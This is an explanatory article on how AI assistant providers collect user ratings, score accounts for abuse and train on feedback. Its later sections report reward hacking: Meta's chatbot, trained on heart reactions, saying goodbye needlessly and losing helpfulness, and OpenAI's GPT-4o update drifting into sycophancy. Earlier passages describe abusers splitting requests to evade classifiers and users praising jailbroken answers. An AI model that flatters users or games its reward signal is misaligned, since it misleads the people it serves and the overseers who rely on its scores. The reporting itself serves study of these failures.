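# User ratings and abuse detection for AI assistants and agents: how they work, how they are gamed and whom they disadvantage

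## What gets rated, by whom, and for what purpose

Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) assistants collect users' ratings of the assistant and also score the users. Users rate the assistant when they click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, pick the better of two replies, or keep or discard what it produced. The company uses these ratings to help decide how the next version of the assistant will behave. It also looks for signs that somebody is using the service to write malware, run scams or plan violence, and uses the resulting scores to help decide who gets a warning, who gets a slower or stricter service and who loses their account.

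An assistant here means a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers a person's messages using a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to write more of it). An agent is an assistant that can also edit files, run commands, browse websites or send email, often taking many steps before anyone looks at the result. Agents make both user ratings and abuse detection harder, because the user may see only the end of an hour's work and the provider may have to judge hundreds of small actions, none of which looks bad alone.

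User ratings and abuse flags are both proxies for things nobody can observe directly. A thumbs-up shows that one person liked an answer, but people often like wrong answers. Messages are flagged because they resemble abuse, as many legitimate messages from nurses and novelists do.

### One conversation, two trails

Suppose a novelist asks an assistant for help with a scene in which a character poisons a dinner guest, and presses for detail about the poison. The assistant declines. The novelist clicks thumbs-down and replies in annoyance that the scene is fiction. This exchange can leave two separate records at the company that runs the assistant.

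A thumbs-down is explicit feedback, meaning a rating that a user gives on purpose. When a user gives one to Claude, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. The company detaches the feedback from the user's ID before using it, does not combine it with the user's other conversations, and may use it to study the service or to train models. ChatGPT users can opt out of training, but if they rate an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation around it, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

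A single rating teaches a model almost nothing, so companies pool ratings and often use them to train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The reward model can then score any number of new answers without a person reading them. Developers use those scores, or the ratings themselves, for preference tuning, which is training that makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them using a mix of reward signals, and adjusts the model towards the responses that scored higher. These signals include whether users like an answer, whether it is correct and safe, and how well it follows OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The novelist's vote may count for a lot or almost nothing,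 depending on how the signals are weighted.

The other trail starts with an abuse classifier, an automated system that judges whether a message, conversation or action breaks the rules. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company builds its classifiers from Claude itself and can run several during a conversation, each detecting one type of harm. If one flags the question about poison, Anthropic can quietly add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company can keep the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, so the scores may outlast the text. Anthropic may also use the flagged chat to train its abuse-detection models.

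A person may eventually review a flagged exchange. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who read the exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. A reviewer can dismiss the case, pass it up for closer study, or find an offence that warrants a ban. After a ban, OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. A reviewer who read the novelist's whole chat would probably dismiss the case.

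Not every flag reaches a person. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud, and its *Abuse monitoring* describes automated review as the default. A language model checks a sample of the flagged material, and employees step in when the automated result is uncertain or automated review is unavailable. Some customers with highly confidential data can get permission to exclude human reviewers, but Microsoft warns them that detection may then be less accurate.

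User ratings and abuse detection overlap in the thumbs-down button. OpenAI suggests it to users who think a safety check was a mistake, but adds that a click will not immediately lift checks on the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* offers a thumbs-down button for reporting inaccurate, biased or harmful answers. Anyone who trains a model on thumbs-downs therefore has to work out whether a click means that the answer was dull, false or dangerous, or that the company misjudged the user.

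### Ratings that nobody meant to give

The novelist's cross reply was also a rating. It was implicit feedback, a judgement that the company infers from behaviour such as keeping an edit or sending an annoyed follow-up. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, relies on this feedback for its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses into reward signals, using them to retrain the agent through reinforcement learning (RL), and shipping a new version as often as every five hours. Most sessions are still short enough for a user's reaction to arrive within an hour of the agent's edit. As agents take on longer jobs, Jackson and colleagues expect reactions to become rarer but more informative, because users will be judging finished work.

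Explicit ratings of agents exist as well, and the same company may handle two of them quite differently. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes asks how the session is going. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, answering records the rating and nothing else, and the company rules out training on it. A separate question then asks whether Anthropic may see the transcript. For people on Anthropic's consumer plans, the possibilities look like this:

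| What happens | What Anthropic keeps | Use in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whole conversation, up to 5 years | Allowed |
| User answers the Claude Code session survey | The rating alone | Ruled out |
| User agrees to share the transcript after the survey | Transcript and session log, up to 6 months | Ruled out |
| A classifier flags the chat | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years | Allowed, for models that detect abuse |

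### What companies do with ratings

Companies use user feedback to choose between versions of a product. In an A/B test, they give different versions to random groups of users and compare how the groups react. OpenAI runs small tests of this kind before releasing a model, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers side by side, and how and how much people use the model. In its tests, Cursor measures whether an agent's edits survive in the user's code and whether the user comes back dissatisfied. The differences can be too small for any one user to notice. Jackson and colleagues report that one round of improvement raised the survival of edits by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%.

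Training uses the same signals, and ratings that enter preference tuning change the model itself, including its answers to people who never rated anything. In an A/B test, by contrast, a misleading rating can at worst lead the company to release the wrong version, which it can withdraw.

Volunteers' ratings also feed public rankings. Arena, a website formerly named Chatbot Arena, shows a visitor two answers to the same prompt from two unnamed models, and reveals the names after the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site does not count votes cast after the names appear, and it converts the rest into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, which turns many pairwise votes into one strength score for each competitor, much as chess ratings summarise many games. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) called the site the de facto standard for comparing generative models, with great influence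 over the press, the industry and academic research. Arena has since added a ranking of agents.

Votes cast to rank models can also be used to train them. In October 2026 Arena reported training image generators on five million of its visitors' votes, which lifted one generator to second place on Arena's own live ranking. The training may well have produced better pictures, but the ranking was no longer an independent check on it.

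### What companies do with risk scores

A risk score is a provider's running estimate of how likely an account is to be abusive. Providers seldom publish how they calculate one. The clearest public example is a Microsoft tool for businesses that build products on Azure. It gives each of their end users an "abuse score" between 0 and 1. Qiyang (2024), in *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*, described the score as a weighted sum of the results of all the classifiers for all categories of harm.

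If violence had a weight of 0.7 and self-harm a weight of 0.3, for example, a user whose messages average 0.9 on violence and 0.2 on self-harm would score 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The system then selects either everyone above a threshold or the N users with the highest scores. In a quiet week, a threshold of 0.6 may select nobody, while a top-ten rule would still select ten users. Microsoft advises businesses to check the score against other information before they slow down or suspend anyone.

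A provider may be scoring a business customer or one of that customer's users. When a company builds a product on a provider's model, the provider sees requests from a single customer, though they may come from thousands of people. Microsoft's own abuse monitoring, which is separate from the tool just described, assesses the customer. OpenAI encourages developers to attach a stable code to each end user so that, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, it can block one person without blocking the business's other users. Without such codes, one persistent abuser can put everyone's access at risk.

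The mildest consequence of a high score is a warning. OpenAI tells users that a warning does not by itself mean a suspension, but further violations may lead to one. For businesses that use Claude through its API, warnings depend on the amount of rule-breaking across their whole account, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

Limits come next, and users may notice them without knowing the cause. OpenAI can delay an answer while it runs extra checks. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said that a series of risky-looking requests about biology or cybersecurity could trigger temporary checks on every request from the account, whatever the subject. It said these checks were not a finding of wrongdoing. Anthropic may temporarily make its filters more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules.

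OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* reserves bans for egregious behaviour, whereas Anthropic reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, including for breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. In a small number of cases, OpenAI also contacts people outside the company. It notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, and it may alert the parents of a teenager who shows signs of acute distress if the family has linked its accounts.

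### Four ways to fail

Even when users rate honestly, they tend to reward agreement, so a model trained on their approval can drift into sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it was sycophantic. Sycophancy is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in ways that do not serve the score's purpose.

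Users can also rate dishonestly. In feedback poisoning, they submit false ratings in the hope that the developer will train on them and change the model in a particular way. They can also vote for a model repeatedly to raise its ranking. Arena invites visitors to vote as often as they like, and hiding the models' names protects the ranking only as long as voters cannot recognise a model by its style. Dishonest raters can have more influence by using Sybil accounts, which are multiple accounts that one person or group controls and passes off as independent users.

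Abusers can try to avoid detection by rephrasing a request, splitting it into pieces that look harmless individually, or spreading the work over several accounts. To detect split requests, Anthropic has a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, so that a pattern across the account becomes visible. Anthropic uses this method for agents that operate a computer, and reviews flagged users before acting against them.

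Ratings and abuse detection may also treat honest users unequally. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) that a single ranking can systematically misrepresent people who want different things from a model, even if every vote is sincere. Abuse detection can mistake an innocent question for a dangerous one. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 handed a user over to a weaker model in response to the question "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, though the same question soon got a normal answer. One such mistake is only a nuisance, but biology students would encounter it more often than most users because they ask about proteins far more often.

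Fixing one of these failures can easily worsen another. A classifier lenient enough to allow every novelist's questions about poison will also allow questions from some people who intend to use it. The obvious defence against planted votes is to discount raters who keep disagreeing with the majority, but this also discounts some honest people with unusual needs.

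## Choosing and collecting user feedback

Most users of AI assistants rarely rate the answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who had an assistant in their code editor. The developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant. In the same sessions, users repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times.

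A company can therefore use a few deliberate ratings or a large amount of user behaviour that it has to interpret. It can also use both if it knows how each can mislead.

### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | How often it arrives | How it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs | Whether a user felt strongly enough about an answer to click | Rarely: 0.6% of replies at Google | Gives no reason, and some clicks are accidents |
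| Emoji reactions | A feeling about one message | Only in apps that offer them | A heart may be for good news or a warm tone |
| Side-by-side choices | Which of two answers a user prefers | As often as the company asks | Both answers may be wrong |
| Written complaints | What went wrong, in the user's words | 199 times in the 40,000 Chinese sessions | The user may be mistaken or have unusual needs |
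| Retries | That the user wanted another answer | About 15,000 times in the same sessions | The user may simply want a second version |
| Accepted code | Whether a user took a suggestion | After almost every suggestion | Bugs may appear later |
| Return visits | Whether the product is still worth using | For every user, but weeks late | Habit, work and rival products also matter |

Side-by-side choices have the advantage that both answers respond to the same request, but people do not read the two answers in the same way. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers to question pairs of models and tracked their eyes by webcam. Workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. They concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but slightly further down in the left-hand one. A company that always put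 its new model on the left would be testing the screen layout along with the model, so it should assign the sides at random.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether eye and mouse movements could reveal which answer a worker preferred, without a click. A model that used these movements predicted the preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with about 55%, barely above chance, for models given only the text. The result may not carry over to ordinary users, since the workers had to rate every answer and 27 of them did 80% of the tasks. Some users would also object to a company recording their mouse movements.

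Accepted code is plentiful, but the acceptance rate depends partly on how often the editor offers a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a new version of Cursor's autocomplete made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. In a chat, users often read an explanation and move on, with nothing to accept.

Other actions are even harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues point out that a user may share an answer because it is good or to complain about it. Emoji reactions are less ambiguous, but they show only how the user felt. Meta has trained an assistant on one of them, the Love Reaction.

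Return visits come closest to what a business wants, but they are the least informative about any particular answer. Nam and colleagues compared the tone of each developer's messages over four weeks with whether the developer used the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, so tone accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who came back. A team that relied on return visits would learn of a problem a month late and would still have to find its cause.

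### Feedback on long agent tasks

Feedback on agents can arrive later and less often than feedback on chatbots. A user who asks a chatbot for a recipe can judge the reply within a minute, but one who asks a coding agent to rebuild a payment system may have nothing to judge until the agent stops hours later, and may not find the worst bug until the following week. A job that takes as long as twenty chat replies may produce only one rating.

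A user's judgement of the finished work is valuable because it covers the whole job. A user can approve every step of a plan and still end up with software that does not run, a failure that only a judgement of the finished work would reveal. But this judgement is hard to learn from. If the agent took 200 actions and the user is unhappy, the developer has to work out which actions caused the problem, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats it as a key obstacle in training agents that build whole code repositories, and as harder still when several agents share the work.

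Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, measured how scarce these verdicts are. They divided 38,241 conversations with the coding agent OpenHands into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared the work finished. They could determine whether a project merged the pull request, meaning that it accepted the proposed changes, for 6% of segments. They could determine code survival, the fraction of a segment's lines still present in the merged version, for 4%.

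Code survival assigns credit more finely than merging does. Suppose an agent writes 200 lines, the user asks for something different, and the agent replaces 150 of those lines before the project merges the result. If merging is the measure, the segments before and after the user's request both count as successes. If code survival is the measure, the first segment scores 50 / 200 = 0.25, because 50 of its 200 lines remain.

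Wang and colleagues then trained models to predict the outcomes from the agent's logs. They measured how often a model ranked a random success above a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model trained on code survival scored 0.69, and its counterpart trained on merges scored 0.58. Both models had also learned from another language model's descriptions of behaviour in every segment, such as skipped tests or a frustrated follow-up. Without those descriptions, the scores were 0.65 for code survival and 0.64 for merges, so the first comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of code survival.

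The case for collecting real outcomes at all is stronger. Models trained only on benchmark tasks scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on real tasks, no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues also trained a coding model on segments whose code had survived intact, which raised the number of benchmark tasks it solved from 233 to 252 out of 500. When they trained it on the same amount of randomly chosen data instead, it solved 231.

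### Feedback inside the conversation

A user's next message can show what they thought of the last answer. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge tone and found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of the developers' messages, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs rating. The model's label matched human judgement in 75% of the cases they checked. It tended to mistake pasted error messages for anger, so they had to remove those first.

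Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked more closely at what such messages contain and whether a model can learn from them. They used two public collections. LMSYS-chat-1M came from Chatbot Arena, where many visitors were testing the models, and WildChat came from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for their chat logs. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, using five categories of feedback:

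- praise for the answer
- a repeated or rephrased request
- a statement that the answer was wrong, with no correction
- a statement that the answer was wrong, with a correction
- a request for missing information

More than half of the messages users sent later in a conversation contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. The models may have failed less often than this suggests. Satisfied users often leave, so people still trying to get what they asked for are overrepresented in long conversations.

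Praise was rare, and the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read examples and found users praising models for answering requests that the models should have refused. In LMSYS-chat-1M, many of the praised answers came from attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its own rules, and the users were encouraging the model to continue. A developer who trained on all praise would reward some of the behaviour that the safety team is trying to prevent. The problem was smaller in WildChat, where the requests that led to praise were on average of higher quality than the rest.

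GPT-4o-mini was poor at detecting feedback in whole conversations. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

To test whether feedback could improve a model, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had criticised. In one version, GPT-4o-mini saw only the user's original request, and in the other it also saw the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the rewritten answers. For Vicuna-7B with WildChat data, using the complaints raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. Using them lowered the score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, from 28.0 to 23.4, below the model's score of 26.0 before any of this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess what users left unsaid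 may make a model worse at following instructions that are already complete.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the grading instead. They asked two models to fix answers that real users had criticised. Gemini 3 Flash addressed the complaint in 89% of cases when it was given the complaint and 70% when it was not. The much smaller Qwen3-8B managed 53% and 26%. A model would be expected to address a complaint more often when given it, and the automated check agreed only weakly with a human's on this data. But feedback also helped when the researchers planted the errors themselves and so knew the right correction. The larger model then succeeded in 96% of cases with feedback and 86% without, and the smaller in 78% and 43%.

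Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases from real users in which a revision made with the user's feedback fixed the problem and one made without it did not, and asked a stronger model to compare the two. Surprisingly, it picked the revision that fixed the problem only 34% of the time for Gemini's revisions and 54% for Qwen's. The judge saw the user's question but not the complaint, so it could easily prefer a smoother answer that still had the fault. Liu and colleagues also relied on automated graders, which may have hidden some of the benefit of feedback. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers and did not train a model on them, so they have not shown that training on complaints works.

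A company also cannot make up for a shortage of ratings by using a model to predict what users would think. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on a set of answers, half of which users had liked. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified 89% of the answers users had liked but only 62% of those they had not. All 26 models leaned towards predicting that users would approve.

Even accurate feedback may apply to only one person. If somebody asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the assistant should remember this for that user but not start giving everyone vegan recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that about 48% of the negative feedback in real conversations contained something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

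### Who bothers to rate

Unhappy users seem more likely to give feedback. Among the developers' messages at Google, negative ones outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one, partly because users more often need to explain what to fix than what went right. If satisfied and dissatisfied users don't leave ratings equally often, the share of thumbs-up ratings will differ from the share of satisfied users.

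In an invented example, an assistant has 10,000 users, of whom 80% are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 3% of the dissatisfied users rate it, the company receives 80 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. Thumbs-up then make up 80 / 140 = 57% of ratings, well below the 80% of users who are satisfied.

Now suppose the company makes the thumbs-down button more prominent and 6% of dissatisfied users start to click it. The company receives 80 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down, and the share of thumbs-up falls to 40%. On a dashboard this would look like a sharp drop in quality, although the assistant has not changed.

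The same 40% could reflect a real decline. If the rating habits had stayed at 1% and 3% and satisfaction had fallen from 80% to 67%, the company would have received about 67 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. The raw counts help to separate the two explanations, because thumbs-up drop only if satisfaction fell. This comparison works only if satisfied users are as likely to rate as before, which the company cannot tell from its ratings.

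A better remedy is to ask a random sample of users for feedback and record how many respond. This reaches people who would never look for a feedback button, though some will still ignore the request. Chang and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that frequent requests can make users less satisfied. An A/B test also helps, since two random groups with the same buttons should have similar rating habits. It can still mislead if the new version changes who rates, for example by ending each answer with an invitation to leave feedback.

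### How many messages a test needs

Rare signals make for very large tests. To compare how often users react to two versions of an assistant, a company can estimate the number of messages needed in each group, n, as follows:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the current reaction rate and p₂ is the rate the company wants to detect. The value of z₁ sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. The value of z₂ sets the chance of detecting a real change, called the test's power, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

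As an invented example, suppose users react to 0.10% of messages and the company wants to detect a rise to 0.11%. The first factor is 2.8², or about 7.85. The term in square brackets is about 0.0021, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.0001², or 0.00000001. So n is about 1.6 million messages in each group. In a test of that size, the company would expect about 1,650 reactions in one group and 1,810 in the other, and would base its decision on that difference of about 165 clicks.

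Halving the improvement that the company wants to detect roughly quadruples the size of the test, to 6.4 million messages per group. Detecting the same 10% relative rise in a more common signal, one that appears in 8% of messages, about as often as sentiment at Google, takes only about 19,000 messages per group. However, a sentiment detector makes mistakes, which blur real differences between versions.

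The formula also assumes that messages are independent, which is false when one user reacts to every message. If each user sends m messages and the correlation between reactions from the same user is r, the company should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. With a hypothetical 20 messages per user and a hypothetical correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and the test needs about 3.2 million messages in each group.

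### What happens to a conversation after a rating

Clicking thumbs up or down can also override a user's privacy settings. OpenAI may train on a conversation that a user has rated, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic does not train on business customers' data by default, but it may train on conversations that their employees rate.

When users send feedback, Google can collect more than the conversation they are rating. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, users who turn off "Keep activity" keep their future chats out of training unless they send feedback. If they do, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, along with uploads and data from connected apps. In Google's research tool Gemini Notebook, however, content from work and school accounts stays out of training even after a rating, according to *What happens when you send feedback*.

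| Service | What the company collects with a rating | Use in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT, personal | Entire conversation | Allowed, even after an opt-out |
| OpenAI's API Playground | Conversation so far, with files, if the organisation has enabled sharing and the user agrees | Allowed |
| Claude, personal or business | Entire conversation, for up to 5 years | Allowed |
| Gemini with "Keep activity" off | Last 24 hours of chats; reviewed material for up to 3 years | Allowed |
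| Gemini Notebook, personal | Prompts, sources, uploads and answers; reviewed material for up to 3 years | Allowed |
| Gemini Notebook, work or school | Prompts, sources, uploads and answers | Ruled out |

Like Anthropic, Google separates feedback from the user's account, and does so before reviewers see it. This removes the user's name from the record, but not from the text if the user typed it there. Anthropic excludes raw data from connected services such as Google Drive unless somebody has copied it into the chat. Owners of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can turn off the rating buttons.

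These rules probably affect who rates. A lawyer working on a client's merger has good reason never to rate a response, so ratings may be scarcest for some of the most demanding work.

### Criteria for choosing a signal

The choice of feedback should depend on what the assistant is for and whether its users can tell when it has succeeded. For a coding agent, how much of its code developers keep and what they correct are useful evidence, because they can often see whether the code works. Patients often cannot tell whether medical advice is right, so their thumbs-up ratings mostly measure how reassuring it sounded. For medical advice, experts should judge a random sample of answers, and the company should trust user ratings only to the extent that they agree with the experts' judgments.

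A company should also calculate how many ratings or other signals it needs before it builds anything, because a signal that takes two months of traffic to detect an improvement is no use to a team that ships every week. Such a team can use a common signal, such as retries, to spot changes quickly and read written complaints to find out why they happened. The team should also check whether people who never rate differ from those who do, for example in language.

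It also helps to ask how a metric could improve without benefiting users. An editor can raise the acceptance rate of its suggestions by offering only the most obvious ones, and an assistant can reduce complaints by wearing people down until they leave. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that over 83% of the conversations ended right after a poor attempt to fix the problem. A system that treated silence as satisfaction would have counted most of those attempts as successes.

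## Training on ratings, and how models learn to game them

A metric that can improve without benefiting users does more harm once a company trains on it. Training makes well-rated answers more common, along with any features that tend to appear in them. If users often click a heart when an assistant wishes them goodnight, training on hearts will make the assistant say goodnight more often, even if every user clicked sincerely.

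### Meta's training on hearts

Meta ran into this problem with its chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press and hold a message to react with a heart, called a Love Reaction, but only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, still chose hearts as a training signal because Meta has enough traffic to collect plenty of them, a heart is easy to read as praise, and people who gave more hearts were more likely to keep using the chatbot.

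Han and colleagues compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were still active between days 8 and 14. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying (the number of users who stay divided by the number who leave). The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

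These correlations are small. If 40% of users normally come back (an invented figure), odds that are 8% higher mean that about 42% do. They also may not be causal. The analysis adjusted for first-day use of the chatbot, but people who are fond of chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back. If a company coaxes an extra heart out of the same person, that person may be no more likely to return.

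The team then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. Because hearts are rare, the team oversampled answers that had one until they made up 10% of the examples. On newer conversations, the reward model ranked a random answer with a heart above a random answer without one about 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals because people rarely reward an assistant for refusing a request.

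The score was very good at predicting which version of the chatbot users would like. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in hearts Meta had recorded when testing that version on real users, and found a correlation of 0.95. A company could reasonably use such a score to reject a bad version before release. But Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to raise the score, so the correlation could not show how well the score would predict what users like once a model was trained to raise it.

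To find out, the team trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, a Meta language model. In each step, the model wrote four answers to a prompt, a reward model picked the best, and training moved the model towards it, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Two other reward models, trained on paid annotators' judgements, scored helpfulness and safety. Their weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

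| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Answers containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0 | n/a | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

A gain of 28% means that users gave about 1.28 hearts per thousand messages instead of 1. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. That calculation assumes that prompts are independent, although one person may send many. The aggressive version's interval, 19% to 37%, is further from zero, so that assumption matters less.

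Hearts increased, but the helpfulness score fell by about 5% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both. The chatbot also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

It also said goodbye more often, even in conversations that were not over. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one, and the reward model scored farewells highly. When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version repeatedly wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

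Meta's way of combining the rewards may have made this easier. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model could not lower the reward for a pointless farewell on the prompts used for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a lovable answer only if it also scores highly on helpfulness, but they did not test this.

Another Meta team later decided against training directly on such reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict thumbs, hearts and whether a user would reply within ten minutes, but found these models too easy to game. Users tended to give the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a useful clarifying question, so a model that predicted thumbs scored long answers higher than clarifying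 questions. Users also gave thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. Meta still used two of the predictions to help select training examples, but relied mainly on trained annotators.

### How a slight preference grows

Sycophancy is harder to notice than a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye, because the user may enjoy it and agreeing with somebody is often correct.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how raters' slight preference for agreement can become a strong habit in a model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual form of preference tuning with a reward model.) In an idealised version of this training, the probability of each answer changes as follows:

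new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. The Bradley-Terry model, which Arena also uses to rank competitors, converts people's choices between pairs of answers into rewards.

In an invented example, a user states something false, and before preference tuning the model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Raters who see one answer of each kind prefer the agreeable one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives a reward difference of ln(62 / 38) = 0.49. If all agreeable answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.49β).

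The odds start at 20 / 80 = 0.25. With β = 1, they rise to 0.25 × 1.63 = 0.41, so the model agrees 29% of the time. With β = 4, they rise to 0.25 × 1.63⁴ = 1.77, and the model agrees 64% of the time. The only difference is that the developer trained harder on the same raters' opinions in the second case.

When raters prefer corrections, the same arithmetic makes corrections more common. To find out which answers real reward models score higher, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeable answers a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger pool made agreement more common on those questions and correction more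 common on the rest.

So the reward models favoured correction most of the time, which fits other evidence that people's preference for agreement is fairly weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded about 42,000 examples from three collections of human preferences. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 8.6 percentage points in votes from Chatbot Arena, 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic collection of crowdworkers' choices, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right.

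The averages obscure a worrying preference in Chatbot Arena for answers that don't push back. When a user made a moral or interpersonal claim that the grader judged invalid, the gap there was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment it was −2.3 points, so people slightly preferred an answer that pushed back.

One possible reason is that Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts will reward sycophancy more than independent raters do, since they often share the prompt's mistakes. The difference between the collections is consistent with this but does not prove it, because the collections also differ in topics, participants and instructions. If the conjecture is right, thumbs and hearts would also reward sycophancy more than independent ratings do, because they always come from the person who asked.

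### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI encountered the problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. In early 2025, it prepared an update to ChatGPT's model, GPT-4o, that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

The combined model did well in most of OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Four employees told the New York Times that users were also more likely to come back daily to this version, known inside the company as HH (*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times).

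Some of OpenAI's testers had concerns about HH before the launch. The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off, was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees quoted in Khaleej Times, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says only that some testers thought the model felt "slightly" off, and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

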